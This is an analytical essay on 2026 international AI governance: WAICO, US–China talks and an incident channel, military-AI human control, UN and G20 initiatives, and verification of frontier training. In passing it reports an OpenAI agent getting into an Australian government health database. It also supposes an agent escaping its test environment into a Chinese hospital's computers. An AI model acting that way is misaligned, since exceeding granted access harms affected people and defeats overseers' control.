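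By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) and Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). The organisation was still preparing to begin full operations.

Unlike Pax Silica, which has only a declaration, WAICO rests on a treaty, though a treaty can bind its members to very little. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, with the stated aims of promoting cooperation and making AI beneficial, safe and fair. China says it will concentrate on practical partnerships and building capacity in the Global South, which is close to the work of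 the Frontier AI Collaborative. None of the stated aims would require China to open a data centre to outsiders.

China also says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. The World Internet Conference report of November 2025, led by the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, recommended a UN-centred system and presented WAICO as a Chinese contribution to global governance. Guterres attended the signing in Shanghai. Guey and colleagues instead interpreted the WAICO proposal as an attempt to create a rival to institutions whose rules China dislikes. Both interpretations could be right, since an organisation can help poorer countries while increasing its host's influence. Kazakhstan joined both the American and Chinese groups within about three weeks, so for now they are not closed blocs.

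### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. During the first summit, in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking" (quoted in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*). Carnegie Endowment researcher Singer (2026) argued that the United States and China would need to lay the foundation for a global conversation, and that 2026 was a much better time to do this than 2024.

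The U.S. and Chinese governments made the written commitments after the second summit, in Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely. The governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The main difference is that the White House text uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology. This is Trump's new name for AI in general, not for the far more capable future systems that OpenAI's founders had in mind in 2023.

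Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to raise through the channel, or what each side would tell the other. According to Huxiu, the two governments disagree about who decides when an incident threatens national security, and China does not want the United States to set the threshold alone. The U.S. trade representative had said that controls on chip exports were not on the agenda.

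Huxiu connects the channel with a near-clash that CNN reported two days before the negotiators met. In the spring, American military analysts used a chatbot to assess information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst saw that the report was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the event to the channel, so the connection rests on timing.

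If the account is right, it suggests an incentive that is not among the four in the 2023 paper. Both governments want to avoid a fight that starts with a software error, and they can work towards that without slowing their own research or showing anyone a model. A channel is therefore much easier to agree on than inspections, and its success would be weak evidence that inspections would follow.

### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

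The day after the third summit, held on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the summit's best-known result, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

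Even a written version would be hard to check, because an officer who looks at each target a program suggests for two seconds and approves them all is still "involved" in the decision. An outsider would need to see how the armed forces use the program in combat, which either country would be very unlikely to show the other.

Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In September, *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) had likewise contrasted Xi's caution with Trump's repeated dismissal of fears that AI threatens humanity. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that the two leaders did agree on the need for minimum guardrails, and that the United States had tightened its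 limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The tighter limits reduced access to chips, which is the incentive most likely to interest China.

### The UN and the G20

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to all 193 member states, as well as companies, researchers and civil-society groups. The United States took part only at working level, and its representative spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Some participants in a later Brookings discussion saw the meeting as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance, while others found it abstract. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

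Governments' interest in AI has grown. In the General Assembly's high-level week that September, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier. On 23 September, France chaired the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The number of speeches is a measure of how much governments worry about AI, but a worried government may still refuse inspections.

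In Barbados on 23 November, Guterres called for a multilateral framework that would go further, with independent oversight within a year. He wanted it to include all countries, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua. The deadline looks optimistic, given how long the UN took just to appoint its scientific panel. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) regard the choice of Guterres's successor as critical for continuing this work.

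A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, and that Britain would pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027. The G20 is a sensible place to try, because it includes the United States, China and Russia but is far smaller than the UN. But its declarations are political promises, and it has no inspectors to check whether members keep them.

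The arrangements differ both in the functions they would perform and in how far they bind anyone.

| Arrangement | Functions from the 2023 paper | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Consensus | Both governments agreed in writing to exchange views, but not to reach any result |
| US–China incident channel | None of the eight; its purpose is to warn and to calm a crisis | Both agreed in writing to establish it, with no published duty to report |
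| Understanding on military AI | Standards, at most | Nobody, as far as the written statements show |
| Pax Silica | Inputs, mainly by securing supplies | Nobody; the declaration is non-binding |
| WAICO | Distribution and consensus | States that ratify the treaty |
| UN Global Dialogue | Consensus | Nobody |
| Guterres's framework | Standards and possibly monitoring | Nobody yet; it is a proposal |
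| Manchester Compact | Standards and possibly monitoring | Nobody yet; it is a proposal |

Only the two proposals include monitoring. Even the G7, whose members are allies, has been cautious. Its ministers oversaw an update to the voluntary reporting scheme for AI companies in May 2026, but the texts from the leaders' June summit did not mention it.

### The sceptics

In October 2026 Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, judged that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who wants a comprehensive ban has to explain how to verify it, and that verification is technically almost impossible. States keep their most advanced work secret, and AI has very many users, is often dual-use, spreads quickly and can become part of many other systems.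 Kozyulin also thought the Pentagon's attitude would matter a great deal, since the American military understands how hard AI is to control.

This is a strong argument against any plan to check what people do with AI, because no inspectorate could examine every drone, laptop and office program that contains a model. It is much weaker against an agency like Belfield's, which would monitor only the largest training runs. Kozyulin's point about secrecy applies to both, and more research on chips will not remove it, because a government can accept that a check would work and still refuse it.

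American critics have focused on the lack of political will. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, predicted that the September summit would bring little agreement. They were mostly right, since it produced only a promise to talk and a channel without rules. Afterwards Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, wrote that the two governments and the AI industry had chosen ceremony over action, and that this might come to be remembered as a fatal blunder. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, put more value on regular contact, because Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis begins. Prescott is right that talking doesn't limit anyone's AI, but in the cargo ship case, a quick conversation between people who already knew each other might have been more useful than a treaty.

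A less obvious obstacle is that an American and a Chinese official could agree on a test that neither is able to carry out. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the people in both countries who know how to test frontier models often have no power to regulate, and those with the power often can't evaluate a model. The American executive order fits this description. It puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of early access to models, and gives only a consultative role to the standards institute that houses the government's AI testing centre.

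### What acceptance of monitoring would look like

More summits, more statements about human control, and membership in bodies like WAICO or the Global Dialogue would not show that the major powers accept monitoring. Summits and statements give rivals no new information, and neither body inspects anything.

The incident channel offers the earliest test of whether the leading AI states would join. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from its test environment and gets into a Chinese hospital's computers. If the US government told China before Chinese investigators had traced the attack, that would be evidence of willingness, because it would be giving a rival embarrassing information it could have withheld. A published rule requiring notification within, say, 24 hours would be stronger evidence, because the other side could point to a failure to notify as a breach.

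A stronger sign would be a law that required companies to report large training runs and let the government check the reports. Without one, neither government could be sure its own companies were complying with an international agreement. The two countries could then exchange some of the results, or let each other's experts test a verification method at a data centre that did no sensitive work, much as American and Soviet scientists did with nuclear tests in 1988. China might agree to let outsiders check the location of imported chips if the United States sold it more of them. Those sales would also show that the United States was willing to make concessions to get monitoring.

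The clearest evidence of willingness to join would be regular access for foreign or international inspectors to records and chips at a data centre that trains frontier models, on terms the host government could not change at will. A single visit to a carefully prepared site would be much weaker evidence. Both countries would also have to keep admitting inspectors after an unwelcome finding.
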